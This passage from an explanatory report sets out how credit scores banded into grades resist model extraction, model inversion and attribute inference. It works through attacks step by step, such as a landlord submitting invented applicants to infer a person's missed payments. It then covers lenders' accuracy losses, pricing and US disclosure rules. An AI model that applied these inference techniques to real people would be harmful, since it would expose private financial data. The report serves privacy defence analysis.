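*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) found that, in chat traffic, monitors of single accounts caught almost no attacks spread over many accounts. Detectors that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar queries caught many of these attacks, but they also flagged customers who were honestly benchmarking the model, and none worked reliably when the attacker controlled only a small share of the accounts. A lender that runs a set of test applicants through a new scorecard before adopting it could trigger the same kind of false alarm.

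The hardest case for Khilar's detectors is an attacker who passes on real users' requests and keeps the answers. In credit, this could be a broker that buys grades for small lenders and uses them to train its own model. Its queries are all about real applicants, so they may look no different from an honest broker's. The owner would have to rely on its contract with the broker, and on how slowly a surrogate learns from the grades of applicants the broker cannot choose.

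## Inferring personal data from scores and grades

Model inversion can target the details of the applicants a service scores or the records of past borrowers used to fit the model. *SoK* considers it critical whose data the attacker reconstructs, and the distinction matters for banding too. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how much a grade hides about an applicant, but the evidence on past borrowers comes from experiments on other kinds of models.

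### Working backwards from one result

Suppose someone knows the scorecard from the running example and knows that an applicant has ten years of credit history and no missed payments. Her score must be 560 − 1.2u, where u is her card utilisation as a percentage. If her exact score is 520, then 1.2u is 40 and her utilisation is 33.3%. If they see only the grade C, her score is at least 520 and below 560, so her utilisation could be anything above 0% up to 33.3%.

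The width of this range is the width of the grade divided by the weight of the unknown characteristic. A middle grade covers 40 points, which leaves a range of 33.3 percentage points for utilisation or ten years for credit history. For missed payments, 40 ÷ 15 is 2.7, so a middle grade leaves at most three possible values. Grades are therefore worst at hiding the characteristics that affect the score most. Missed payments are probably also what an applicant would least like a landlord to know about.

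Some people get less protection than this. Take an applicant with an unused card and 20 years of history:

| Missed payments | Exact score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | A |
| 1 | 585 | B |
| 2 | 570 | B |
| 3 | 555 | C |
| 4 | 540 | C |
| 5 | 525 | C |
| 6 | 510 | D |

An A or a D reveals the exact number. Similarly, if an applicant with ten years of history and no missed payments gets a B, her utilisation must be zero.

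Grades hide much more when the attacker is missing two facts. Suppose the landlord knows that an applicant has ten years of history, but not their utilisation, which comes in whole percentages, or their number of missed payments. A grade of D leaves 152 possibilities, while an exact score of 500 leaves three: 50% utilisation with no missed payments, 25% with two, or 0% with four.

An attacker who doesn't know the formula can still use an applicant's grade to narrow down her number of missed payments if the service lets users type in the figures. They submit her known details seven times, once with each possible number of missed payments, and see which answers match her grade. An explanation returned with the grade may narrow the range further. *SoK* describes an attack by Toma and Kikuchi that recovers a person's whole record from a linear model if the explanation gives the exact contribution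 of each characteristic.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, study this kind of inference from a label alone. Their example is a health service that recommends insulin. An onlooker who sees the recommendation on a shared screen, and knows the user's age, gender and height, can narrow down the user's body mass index. The onlooker may not need to see the screen, because whether the service makes an offer can reveal the recommendation. Similarly, if a lender advertises an interest rate for each grade, a borrower's rate would reveal their grade.

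Jin and colleagues measure privacy by the length of the range of values that fit the label, as in the utilisation example. Their defence classifies many randomly altered copies of each input and returns the most common label, so that similar people get the same one. In one test this lengthened the median range by about 27%, from 23.50 to 29.96. The owner of a scorecard can lengthen the range more simply by widening the grades, although lenders then learn less about each applicant.

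### Watching a grade change

People apply for credit more than once, and a second grade can narrow the range inferred from the first. Suppose that the applicant with ten years of history and a C misses a payment, and that her former husband finds out because they share the loan. Her score is now 545 − 1.2u. If her utilisation hasn't changed since the first grade, a second C means it is at most 20.8%, and a drop to a D means it is between 20.8% and 33.3%.

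Time alone can have the same effect, because each year of history adds 4 points. Suppose another applicant with no missed payments and ten years of history gets a D, which puts his utilisation between 33.3% and 66.7%. If he still gets a D at 12 years but a C at 13, his utilisation is between 40% and 43.3%. This is a boundary search that needs no invented applicants. It would rarely work so well, since few people keep the same utilisation for three years. It would work better on a characteristic that seldom changes, such as owning a home.

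Exact scores reveal far more than grades over time. If a score falls by exactly 15 points from one month to the next, an observer who knows nothing else about the person can guess that the likely cause is a missed payment. A change in utilisation alone couldn't cause that drop, because it would have to be 12.5 percentage points, and the service measures utilisation in whole percentage points. With grades, the observer sees a change only if the person was less than 15 points above a cut-off. If scores are spread evenly within the middle grades, about 62% of people in those grades could miss a payment and keep their grade.

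### Attacks on the people in the training data

The attacker in these examples sees the model's output for a particular person. Attacks on training data usually start instead from the person's true outcome, which in credit would be whether a past borrower repaid.

In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, built on an earlier attack against a model that suggests doses of the drug warfarin. The attacker knows a patient's dose and everything about the patient except one genetic marker. For each possible value of the marker, the attacker runs the model and computes

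weight = (how well the model's prediction fits the known dose) × (how common the value is)

The value with the highest weight is the attacker's guess.

The same calculation works for a grade. Suppose a landlord knows that an applicant has 50% utilisation, ten years of history and a D grade. Together, these facts mean she has missed either no payments or one. If 80% of people have missed none and 10% have missed one, the chance that she has missed none is 80 ÷ 90, or 89%.

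Fredrikson and colleagues tried the method on two decision trees that BigML users had published. One predicted how people like their steak, and the attacker tried to infer who had admitted to cheating on a partner. The other predicted how happy people were in their marriages, and the attacker tried to infer who had watched an X-rated film in the past year. The basic attack used only the tree's labels and published statistics about the data and the tree's errors. A stronger version also used the number of training records at each leaf, which BigML revealed if the owner made the whole tree public.

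| Attack | Steak survey: "yes" guesses that were right | Steak survey: true "yes" answers found | Marriage survey: "yes" guesses that were right | Marriage survey: true "yes" answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 85.7% | 21.1% | 38.8% | 1.0% |
| Labels and leaf counts | 100% | 21.1% | 100% | 0.7% |

With leaf counts, the attacker never wrongly accused anyone, but identified very few people in the marriage survey. People in the training data were at much greater risk than people outside it. A scoring service has no reason to publish leaf counts, so the first row better shows what its clients could do. Banding wouldn't have changed those results, because the attack didn't use confidence values.

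The same paper's best-known attack reconstructs faces from a model that recognises 40 people and returns its confidence that a photograph shows a given person. The attacker starts with a blank image and keeps adjusting the pixels to raise the model's confidence that it shows one chosen person. Fredrikson and colleagues showed the resulting images to online workers, along with five photographs, and asked them to pick out the person or say that none of the photographs matched. For the simplest model, a softmax regression, the workers were right 75% of the time, and the most skilled were right almost 95% of the time.

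An attacker who can't see inside the model has to change each pixel very slightly to find out how it affects the confidence value. Fredrikson and colleagues therefore tried rounding the confidence values to hide these small effects. They rounded to the nearest 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.05 the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image at all. They concluded that model owners can avoid these kinds of attacks with negligible loss of usefulness.

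Letter grades are about as coarse as the rounding that worked, since a C covers chances of repayment from 89% to 94%. But Fredrikson and colleagues say they didn't test attacks adapted to the rounding, so their result may overstate the protection.

Reconstruction would reveal little from a scorecard in any case. An attacker who adjusts an invented applicant to get the highest possible score arrives at someone with an unused card, 30 years of history and no missed payments, which describes an ideal applicant rather than any particular borrower. A formula with four numbers, fitted to thousands of people, can hold very little information about any one of them. A large decision tree can hold more, because some of its leaves may contain only a few people.

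### Inference from labels alone

Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, designed an attack on services that return only labels. The attacker has a list of people and knows the true outcome that the model predicts for each of them, along with every attribute except one sensitive one. In their main example, the model predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, and the attacker wants to know who is married.

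1. The attacker submits each person twice, once as married and once as single.
2. If only one version gets the correct income label, the attacker assumes that this version is the true one.
3. The attacker trains a second model on the people from step 2, to predict marital status from income and the other known attributes.
4. The attacker uses the second model to guess the marital status of everyone on the list.

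When the target was a decision tree, step 2 gave an answer for 9,263 of the 35,222 people in the training data, and 78% of those answers were right. The full attack was correct for 70% of people, compared with 52% for guessing "single" for everyone. An attack that also used confidence values did no better. Mehnaz and colleagues point out that rounding or adding noise to confidence values is useless against an attacker who ignores them.

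Results on other data were mixed. On a larger version of the marriage survey, the attack was barely better than guessing. Of the people it picked out, 21% had watched an X-rated film, compared with 20% of everyone in the data. On the steak survey, it guessed people's age group correctly 40% of the time, while always choosing the most common group would have been right 28% of the time. For 75 people, the tree predicted their steak preference correctly with only one age group, and the attack guessed the age group of 96% of them correctly. The tree was trained on only 331 people and predicted 96% of their preferences correctly, so it had probably memorised many of them, which a scorecard based on thousands of loans is unlikely to do.

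The income results also look less alarming on closer inspection. The attack guessed "married" for 99% of people who earned over $50,000 and for 0.2% of everyone else. In effect, it had learned a single rule, that high earners are married, and 86% of them were. The attack worked equally well on people whose records weren't in the training data.

Attackers can also reconstruct images from labels. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, estimate the missing confidence value from how easily the label changes. The attacker collects other images of the target person, adds random noise to them, and counts how often the model now gets the name wrong. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the error rate is μ, the distance to the boundary is about

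d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 16%, for instance, puts the images about one standard deviation from the boundary. The attacker then trains a simple model to convert distances into confidence values, and a neural network to turn those values into a picture.

The pictures were recognisable for handwritten digits and for one of two sets of faces. On that set of faces, the error was 0.221, compared with 0.179 for an attack that used all the confidence values. Neither attack worked well on the other set of faces or on photographs of animals and vehicles. In a separate test on a face classifier, Jin and colleagues found that another label-only attack succeeded 73% of the time, but their defence reduced this to 4%.

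Hiding confidence values therefore doesn't reliably prevent reconstruction of faces. But Ye and colleagues' attacker already needs some pictures of the person, and the attack produces a typical image for the person's name. The equivalent for a credit service would be a typical borrower with a D rather than a particular person. Ye and colleagues left models other than image classifiers to future work.

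### Inference or ordinary guesswork

Anyone with census data could find a rule such as "high earners are married" without access to a model. Statisticians use the term imputation for filling in a missing value from what is known about similar people. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, argue that most of the attacks published by then only did this. They reran several, including the version of Mehnaz and colleagues' attack that uses confidence values, and these mostly did worse than always guessing the most common value.

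In a stricter test, they trained a neural network on 50,000 hospital records to predict which surgical procedure a patient had. The attacker had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from a group of 10,000, about 28% of whom were Hispanic. The attacker also had some complete records from the same population, which imputation requires. The table shows the share of the 100 picks that were correct.

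| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation alone | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Imputation and the model's confidence values | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Imputation and the model's internal workings | 64% | 51% | 50% |

Access to the model made no real difference with 5,000 records. With 50 records, imputation was worse than picking patients at random, and an attacker who could see inside the network did twice as well. This attacker found the ten neurons whose activity was most closely related to ethnicity. Confidence values helped much less, and in most tests their effect was within the margin of error.

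The attacks worked about equally well on people inside and outside the training data. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that the model reveals facts about the population, not about the individuals who supplied the records. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the model, didn't reduce the leak. Refusing to supply a record wouldn't protect someone either. They add that a person harmed by a correct guess has no reason to care whether it was inferred from the population or from their own record.

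The objection is strong against attacks on training data, but it doesn't apply to someone who works out 33.3% utilisation from an exact score. The model computed that score from the applicant's own utilisation, which no census table contains. A fair test of a grade is how much it changes the estimate an attacker could have made without it. The landlord's estimate that the applicant with the D had missed no payments rose modestly, from 80% to 89%. If she had got an E, the chance that she had missed at least two payments would have risen from 10% to 100%.

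Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, reply that averages over a whole data set hide groups that are much more exposed. Mehnaz and colleagues had found that one version of their attack guessed marital status correctly for 86% of women but only 62% of men. Kabir and colleagues looked for the cause by resampling census and hospital records to strengthen the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the outcome. As the correlation rose, Mehnaz and colleagues' attack improved, both in the version that uses confidence values and in the one that doesn't. Imputation showed no such trend, and neither did Jayaraman and Evans's attack on a network's neurons. When Kabir and colleagues raised the correlation for one sex and lowered it for the other, both versions of Mehnaz and colleagues' attack did better on the first and worse on the second.

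Imputation and the attack on neurons fell behind because they relied on the attacker's own records, which kept the original, weaker correlation. For imputation, this fits Jayaraman and Evans's finding that a model helps most when the attacker knows little about the population. The experiment is still a warning for lenders, since analysts choose scorecard characteristics for their relation to repayment.

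Kabir and colleagues also devised a way to find the exposed groups. The attacker switches the sensitive attribute in each record and measures how much the model's confidence changes, since larger changes suggest a stronger correlation. Grades would hide most of these changes, unless the attacker had a copy of the model that returned exact scores.

### Copying the model first

Fredrikson and colleagues' attack on faces is slow when the attacker has to query the model for every small change to an image. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by extracting the model first and then attacking the copy. They used the same softmax model of 40 faces, which had 412,160 unknown parameters, and fitted a copy to the answers from 41,216 queries. They sent only a tenth as many queries as there were unknowns, but each answer contained 40 probabilities. The copy's probabilities were typically within about a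 thousandth of the original's.

| | Direct attack | Extraction, then inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Queries for one face | about 20,600 | 41,216 |
| Queries for all 40 faces | about 800,000 | 41,216 |
| Time for all 40 faces | 16 hours | about 11 hours |

The faces recovered from the copied model looked the same as those recovered from the original. Attacking the original directly takes fewer queries for a single face, but extracting a copy takes the same number of queries however many faces are then recovered. For all 40 faces, extraction needs about a twentieth as many queries as the direct attack.

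Extraction can expose training data without a separate inversion step. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked kernel logistic regression, a less common type of model that makes predictions by comparing each input with stored training examples. Those examples are among the unknowns in the extraction equations, so solving the equations also recovered recognisable images of the stored handwritten digits.

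Fredrikson and colleagues' rounding defence relies on the attacker having to use the rounded answers. But a copy of the model returns unrounded answers, even if it was made from rounded ones. So if an attacker can extract a model from its grades, returning grades only makes extraction harder and doesn't prevent attacks that need exact scores. Extraction from labels alone might take too much effort to be worthwhile for a face model with 412,160 unknowns, but it takes only about forty queries for the running scorecard example.

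The landlord who submits each possible number of missed payments uses seven queries per applicant, so copying the scorecard takes fewer queries in total from the sixth applicant on. Copying is also harder to notice, because the forty queries can all be about invented people, and the landlord can then test real applicants in private, where query limits and detectors have no effect. If the cut-offs are secret, the landlord can still build a copy in units of utilisation. For the applicant with ten years of history, no missed payments and a C, that copy also gives a utilisation above 0% and up to 33.3%.

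But a copy of the model can't narrow that range, which already assumes that the attacker knows the formula perfectly. The remaining uncertainty is about the applicant's exact score, which the copy doesn't contain. Banding therefore still protects her utilisation after the formula has leaked, as long as nobody discloses her exact score.

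## What lenders lose when scores become grades

Grades also hide information from honest lenders. How much this matters to a lender depends on whether it uses scores to rank applicants, set interest rates or decide whom to refuse.

### Ties in the ranking

Lenders often use the AUC, or "area under the curve", to measure how well a score ranks borrowers. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted had a lower score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

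Banding never reverses the order of two borrowers, but it creates ties. If a defaulter has 485 points and a repayer has 515, the exact scores rank them correctly and the pair counts as 1 towards the AUC. Both borrowers get a D, so with grades the pair counts as one half. A wrongly ranked pair rises from 0 to one half if both borrowers get the same grade, but a useful score ranks fewer pairs wrongly than correctly, so banding normally lowers the AUC.

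Suppose a lender has 200 borrowers in each grade, and that fewer of them default than the running scorecard predicts:

| Grade | Default rate | Defaulters | Repayers | Repayers in better grades, plus half of those in the same grade | Pairs counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2 | 198 | 99 | 198 |
| B | 2% | 4 | 196 | 296 | 1,184 |
| C | 4% | 8 | 192 | 490 | 3,920 |
| D | 8% | 16 | 184 | 678 | 10,848 |
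| E | 20% | 40 | 160 | 850 | 34,000 |

Each defaulter with a D, for example, ranks below the 586 repayers with an A, B or C and ties with the 184 repayers who also have a D. Ties count as half, so the total is 586 + 92 = 678. The last column adds up to 50,150. There are 70 defaulters and 930 repayers, or 65,100 possible pairs, so the AUC is 50,150 ÷ 65,100 = 0.770.

Merging grades lowers the AUC, but by very different amounts:

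| Grades that the lender sees | Number of cut-offs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 4 | 0.770 |
| ABC, D, E | 2 | 0.752 |
| AB, C, DE | 2 | 0.730 |
| ABC, DE | 1 | 0.715 |
| ABCD, E | 1 | 0.700 |
| A, B, CDE | 2 | 0.672 |

A single line between C and D gives a better ranking than two cut-offs at the top of the scale. When two neighbouring grades have the same number of borrowers, n, merging them costs

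n × (difference in defaulters) ÷ 2

correct pairs. Merging D and E costs 200 × 24 ÷ 2 = 2,400 pairs, while merging A and B costs only 200. An owner who wants few grades should therefore put the cut-offs where the default rate changes fastest, which here is among the riskiest borrowers.

The same formula shows what the lender loses without exact scores. If the default rate is 14% in the upper half of grade E and 26% in the lower half, splitting the grade in two would raise the AUC from 0.770 to 0.780.

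Iyer and colleagues found that the exact credit scores behind 17,212 Prosper loans had an AUC of 0.625. The default rates they report for each of Prosper's old seven categories imply an AUC of about 0.621 for the category alone. This loss of about 0.004 is less than half the 0.01 improvement that they say the industry considers noteworthy.

But Prosper's scores had little accuracy to lose. *Credit Scores* (2024) tested a widely used score on a representative sample of Americans and found an average AUC of about 0.85. That score ranks people much better than Prosper's did, so banding it would probably lose more accuracy. The same study built a machine-learning model from credit-report data that had an average AUC of about 0.91, and found that the conventional score put 41% of consumers in a risk category that didn't match their actual chance of default. Many lenders might therefore gain more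 accuracy from a better model than they would lose by banding.

### One interest rate for a whole grade

A small loss of AUC can still mean a large error in price for an individual borrower. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, pays 5% for its money and recovers nothing from defaulters. To break even on a borrower whose chance of default is p, it has to charge

rate = 1.05 ÷ (1 − p) − 1

If scores are spread evenly within each grade, then under the odds from the running example's scorecard, 8.2% of C borrowers and 15.2% of D borrowers default. The lender therefore charges C borrowers 14.4% interest and D borrowers 23.8%.

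| Score | Grade | Chance of default | Break-even rate for this borrower | Rate for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 559 | C | 6.0% | 11.7% | 14.4% |
| 520 | C | 11.1% | 18.1% | 14.4% |
| 519 | D | 11.3% | 18.4% | 23.8% |
| 500 | D | 15.0% | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| 480 | D | 20.0% | 31.3% | 23.8% |

The borrower with 519 points pays $54 too much on a $1,000 loan, and the one with 480 pays $75 too little. These errors cancel out across the grade, so a lender without competitors loses nothing.

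If a rival that sees exact scores offers a better rate to everyone in grade D with at least 500 points, the first lender keeps only the riskier half, of whom 17.4% default. At 23.8% interest, it now loses about $27 on every $1,000 it lends. It could raise its rate to 27.1%, but then the safest of the remaining borrowers would also have a reason to leave.

Economists call this adverse selection, and Freedman and Jin (2010) looked for it on Prosper in *Learning by Doing with Asymmetric Information*. They say Prosper showed categories instead of scores for privacy reasons. They split most categories into halves of 20 points and found that more loans went to borrowers in the lower half (600 to 619, for example) than in the upper half (620 to 639). New accounts at the credit bureau Experian, where lenders could use exact scores, showed no such pattern. Adverse selection would produce the pattern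 on Prosper, since a borrower with 620 to 639 points could probably get a better offer elsewhere. However, Prosper also attracted many people with very low scores, and Freedman and Jin point out that this could explain part of the pattern.

### A point either side of a cut-off

The borrowers with 519 and 520 points are almost equally risky, and their break-even rates differ by 0.3 percentage points. But because they fall in different grades, they are charged 23.8% and 14.4%, a gap of 9.4 percentage points. One percentage point of card utilisation changes the score by 1.2 points, so a slightly larger grocery bill in the week of the application could cost a borrower $94 on a $1,000 loan.

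Narrower grades make the jumps smaller. If the owner splits every grade into two 20-point grades, the rates on either side of 520 become 20.7% and 16.1%, so the jump falls to 4.6 percentage points. But this creates more cut-offs that a borrower can narrowly miss, and an attacker learns more from each grade.

Some lenders create such jumps even when they know the exact score. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from American lenders, charges them a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Its *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) has nine score ranges, most of them 20 points wide. For a typical home-purchase loan of just under 80% of the home's value, the fee is 0.875% for any score from 740 to 759 and 1.25% at 739, a difference of $1,500 on a $400,000 mortgage.

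A lender that already sets prices by score range loses nothing if the service's grades use the same cut-offs. But a grade covering 720 to 759 would be a problem for a lender selling mortgages to Fannie Mae, whose fees vary within that range. The lender couldn't tell whether the fee on a particular loan would be, for example, $3,500 or $5,000.

### When the lender's own cut-off falls inside a grade

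Approval decisions have the same problem. Suppose a lender earns $177 on each $1,000 loan that a borrower repays and loses the whole $1,000 on each default. It then breaks even at odds of about 5.65 to 1, which is a score of 500, right in the middle of grade D. It has 200 applicants with a D, spread evenly over the grade:

| Decision | Loans made | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Lend to those with 500 points or more | 100 | about $2,400 |
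| Lend to everyone with a D | 200 | about −$400 |
| Refuse everyone with a D | 0 | $0 |

Only a lender with exact scores can choose the first row. A lender with grades does best to refuse everyone, including 100 people it would have been glad to lend to.

If the lender's cut-off were 520 or 480, banding wouldn't change any of its decisions. If it were 485, the lender would accept the whole grade and lose a little money on the few applicants between 480 and 485. The loss is therefore greatest for a lender whose cut-off is near the middle of a wide grade, especially if many of its applicants score near the cut-off.

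The owner could set different cut-offs for each client. But two clients could then narrow down an applicant's score by comparing her grades, much as one client can when the owner moves the cut-offs.

### What Prosper's lenders worked out for themselves

Lenders can recover some of the information that grades hide. Iyer and colleagues found that lenders on Prosper inferred about a third of it, and the researchers' method of measuring this explains what other lenders could hope to recover.

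Borrowers asked for three-year loans of up to $25,000 and stated the highest interest rate they would accept. Lenders then bid to fund parts of the loan, and competition among them brought the rate down. The median loan had 60 lenders. Each request included financial details, a written description and sometimes a photograph.

If lenders had known only the category, the average interest rate would have been flat within each category and dropped at each border. If they had worked out the exact scores, the rate would have fallen smoothly as scores rose. The actual pattern was in between. On funded loans, the rate fell by 0.55 percentage points across a typical category and by another 2.18 at its border. Between the lowest and highest scores it fell by 18.3 points, of which 5.2, or 28%, came within categories.

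Funded loans leave out the cases where lenders wanted a higher rate than the borrower would accept. Iyer and colleagues therefore used all 194,033 loan requests, funded or not, to estimate the rates that lenders would have offered. The estimated rates fell by 4.11 percentage points for every 40-point rise in credit score, and 33% of this fall came within credit categories.

The researchers also calculated that ideal use of the information they could turn into data, which excluded most of the content of the photographs and descriptions, would have recovered 42% of the hidden difference. Lenders recovered 29% from that information, or 69% of that maximum. A further 4% seems to have come from the photographs and descriptions, but it was too small to distinguish from chance.

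The table lists the details that helped most and shows how much each helped, as a share of the hidden difference. "Riskier" means the four lowest categories, and "safer" means the three highest.

| Information | All borrowers | Riskier | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts now overdue | 7.9% | 11.0% | 4.5% |
| Highest rate the borrower would accept | 6.4% | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| Credit inquiries in the past six months | 5.4% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
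| Amount overdue | 5.1% | 8.5% | 1.5% |
| Debt compared with income | 4.8% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| Everything in the listing | 32.8% | 24.4% | 41.7% |

The rows don't add up to the total because the listings contained many other details, some of which led lenders away from the exact score. Most of the useful ones were ordinary financial data that a bank would also have. The exception is the highest rate the borrower would accept. Kawai, Onishi and Uetake (2012) explain in *Signaling in Online Credit Markets* that a borrower who names a high rate is more likely to get a loan but can expect to pay more for it, so naming a low rate can be a credible sign of low risk. Iyer and colleagues suggest that safer borrowers lose less by being turned down because they can borrow elsewhere.

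Lenders inferred much less about riskier borrowers, and wide grades usually harm the ranking of those borrowers most. A lender to people with poor credit would therefore have more reason to object to grades than one whose customers are mostly safe.

Lenders also picked up on information that wasn't reflected in the score. Their interest rates predicted default with an AUC of 0.682, compared with 0.625 for the exact score, which they couldn't see. The rates also predicted default better than the score within each of the seven categories, although in one the difference could have been due to chance. The exact score could still have been useful to lenders. A statistical model that combined it with the standard financial data reached 0.710, but the researchers fitted that model to loans whose outcomes they already knew, while lenders had to set rates without knowing the outcomes.

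### Why a rating agency might choose grades

Agencies that rate companies' debt use only about two dozen grades, although they could describe the risk of default much more finely. Economists have proposed several reasons why agencies might deliberately use so few grades, none of which involves protecting a model.

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that a monopoly certifier can profit most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard. In a simple example, three companies sell bonds worth $20, $60 and $100, and buyers assume that any unrated bond is worth $20. The rating agency charges each company the same fee for a rating.

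- With exact ratings, the agency can charge $40, which the two better companies will pay, or $80, which only the best one will. Either way it earns $80.
- If it certifies only that a bond is worth at least $20, all three companies can get a certificate, and buyers pay the average value of $60 for a certified bond. Every company gains $40 from being certified, so the agency can charge all three $40 and earn $120.

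The company with the $100 bond would prefer an exact rating, and a rival agency could offer one. This fits Lizzeri's finding that competition can lead to full disclosure.

The argument also assumes that companies can't change the quality of what they sell. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that if they can, an agency has to reveal information to give them a reason to improve. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds that when sellers choose their quality, the agency's best policy can range from full disclosure to partial and noisy information.

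Consumer credit scores don't fit these conditions well. Lenders, not applicants, usually pay for them, and applicants can improve their scores by paying down their credit cards. Applicants also can't easily refuse to be scored, and *Coarse Grades* finds that voluntary labels tend to be coarse and mandatory ones fine-grained. In America, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label for large appliances gives the actual figures.

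Goel and Thakor (2015), in *Information reliability and welfare*, offer a different explanation, in which the agency cares about both the companies it rates and the investors who rely on the ratings. It would like to inflate ratings, but only slightly. Suppose it could report any score and added ten points to each. Investors would expect this and subtract ten, so the agency would be tempted to add more, and nobody could take its scores at face value. If there are only a few wide grades, the agency can exaggerate only by moving a company up a whole grade. If the cut-offs are in the right places, that is more than it wants to exaggerate, so it prefers to report the true grade.

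This works only if investors can't check the agency's information. A scorecard applies the same formula to every applicant, and lenders can compare its scores with later repayments, so a scoring service has much less room to inflate them. *Seller-paid Ratings* (2022) similarly finds that, in its model, precise ratings are possible only if the seller's payments to the agency are public. Secret payments lead to coarse ratings that waste information.

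Coarse ratings can also be good for borrowers and the economy. *Can information imprecision be valuable?* (Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor, 2024) considers good companies, bad companies and a middle group whose projects succeed only if the managers make an effort. With precise ratings, the middle group would pay such high interest that the effort isn't worthwhile, so nobody lends to it. If the rating agency puts the good companies and the middle group in the same grade, the good companies subsidise the rest, and the lower rate can make the effort worthwhile. But if the agency's fee is too high, the subsidy isn't large enough, and coarse ratings only help bad projects get financed.

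Prosper's categories provide a rough test of whether cheaper loans have this effect on consumers. Interest rates jumped at the borders between categories, but the borrowers on either side were almost the same. Iyer and colleagues used these jumps and found no evidence that higher rates caused more defaults, though their estimate was imprecise.

These theories also differ on the effect of competition. In Goel and Thakor's model, it can make ratings coarser. Biswas and colleagues find that it can make them coarser or finer, depending on how profitable the borrowers' projects are and how much precision costs the agency.

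Online lending platforms have another reason to withhold detail, and it may apply more closely to a scoring service with both large and small clients. Vallee and Zeng (2019), in *Marketplace Lending*, argue that skilled investors help a new platform by screening its borrowers, but also take the best loans and leave the worse ones to everyone else. As the platform gets better at screening borrowers itself, it benefits from telling investors less. According to PYMNTS's *Why Marketplace Lending Needs Less Transparency, Not More*, LendingClub cut the variables it shared with investors from 100 to 50 in 2014. Vallee and Zeng found that skilled investors outperformed the others, but by less once a platform shared less information.

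## What applicants are owed when they receive a grade

Applicants also lose information when the service returns a grade instead of an exact score. A lender can partly make up for the missing score by looking at a borrower's income and accounts, but the borrower already knows those. She wants to know why she got a D and how far she is from a C, and she can't learn either from the grade.

### Three people with the same D

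Three applicants each have ten years of history, no missed payments and a card limit of $5,000.

| Utilisation | Exact score | Grade | Card debt to pay off for a C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 519.2 | D | $50 |
| 50% | 500 | D | $850 |
| 66% | 480.8 | D | $1,650 |

The first applicant could probably reach a C within weeks if she knew how close she was. With only the letter grade, she can't tell her position from that of the other two applicants.

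A grade also hides progress. If the third applicant pays off $1,600, her utilisation falls to 34% and her score rises by 38.4 points. Her odds of repayment rise from about 4 to 1 to nearly 8 to 1, but she still has a D. Paying off another $50 would get her a C, but she may well decide that paying down the card makes no difference, and stop.

Grades also make errors harder to notice. Suppose a credit bureau wrongly records a missed payment for the applicant with 500 points. Her score drops to 485, which is still a D. Months later she pays her card down to 33% and should have 520.4 points and a C, but the error leaves her with 505.4 and a D. An exact score would have shown an unexplained drop of 15 points straight away. As with a genuine missed payment, most people in the middle grades could have such an error on file without any change of grade.

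### Reason codes come from the exact score

Banding is the last step in the calculation, so the service still has the points that each characteristic added or took away, and can use them to produce reason codes, the short list of main factors that lowered a score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the American rules on refusing credit, describes two acceptable methods for choosing these factors in its official interpretation. Both compare the applicant's points on each characteristic with an average, either for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or for all applicants.

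Suppose a lender requires a C, and take the applicant with 500 points. The averages here are invented.

| Characteristic | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Difference | Average for all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% utilisation | −60 | −36 | −24 | −48 | −12 |
| 10 years of history | +40 | +48 | −8 | +60 | −20 |
| No missed payments | 0 | −12 | +12 | −9 | +9 |

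Her main problem is high utilisation under the first method, but under the second it is a short credit history, which she can only fix by waiting. Neither method uses the grade, so a service that returns only letter grades can send the same reason codes as one that returns exact scores.

The codes can even reveal an error that the grade doesn't show. With the false missed payment on file, the applicant gets −15 points for that characteristic, which is below both averages, so "missed payments" is listed third. Someone who has never missed a payment would know that something was wrong. But a commercial scorecard has more characteristics, and the CFPB's interpretation suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so a small error might not be listed. Reason codes also don't include amounts. By the first method, the applicants with 50% and 66% utilisation would both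 get "high card utilisation" as their main reason, although one needs to pay off $850 and the other $1,650. The applicant with 34% would be told that her main problem is a short history, even though paying off $50 would get her a C.

### What American lenders must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit either to give the applicant its reasons or to tell her that she has a right to them (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives her 60 days to ask for them and the lender 30 days to answer.

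A lender that refuses an applicant must give specific reasons. Under the CFPB's text of the regulation, it isn't enough to tell her that she failed to reach a qualifying score, so "you got a D and we require a C" wouldn't be enough either. A lender that sees only the D can't work out what caused it. A service that switches to grades therefore has to keep sending reason codes, or its clients can't lawfully refuse anyone based on those grades.

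A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, deals with the score itself.

| Situation | Who must disclose | What the applicant receives |
|---|---|---|
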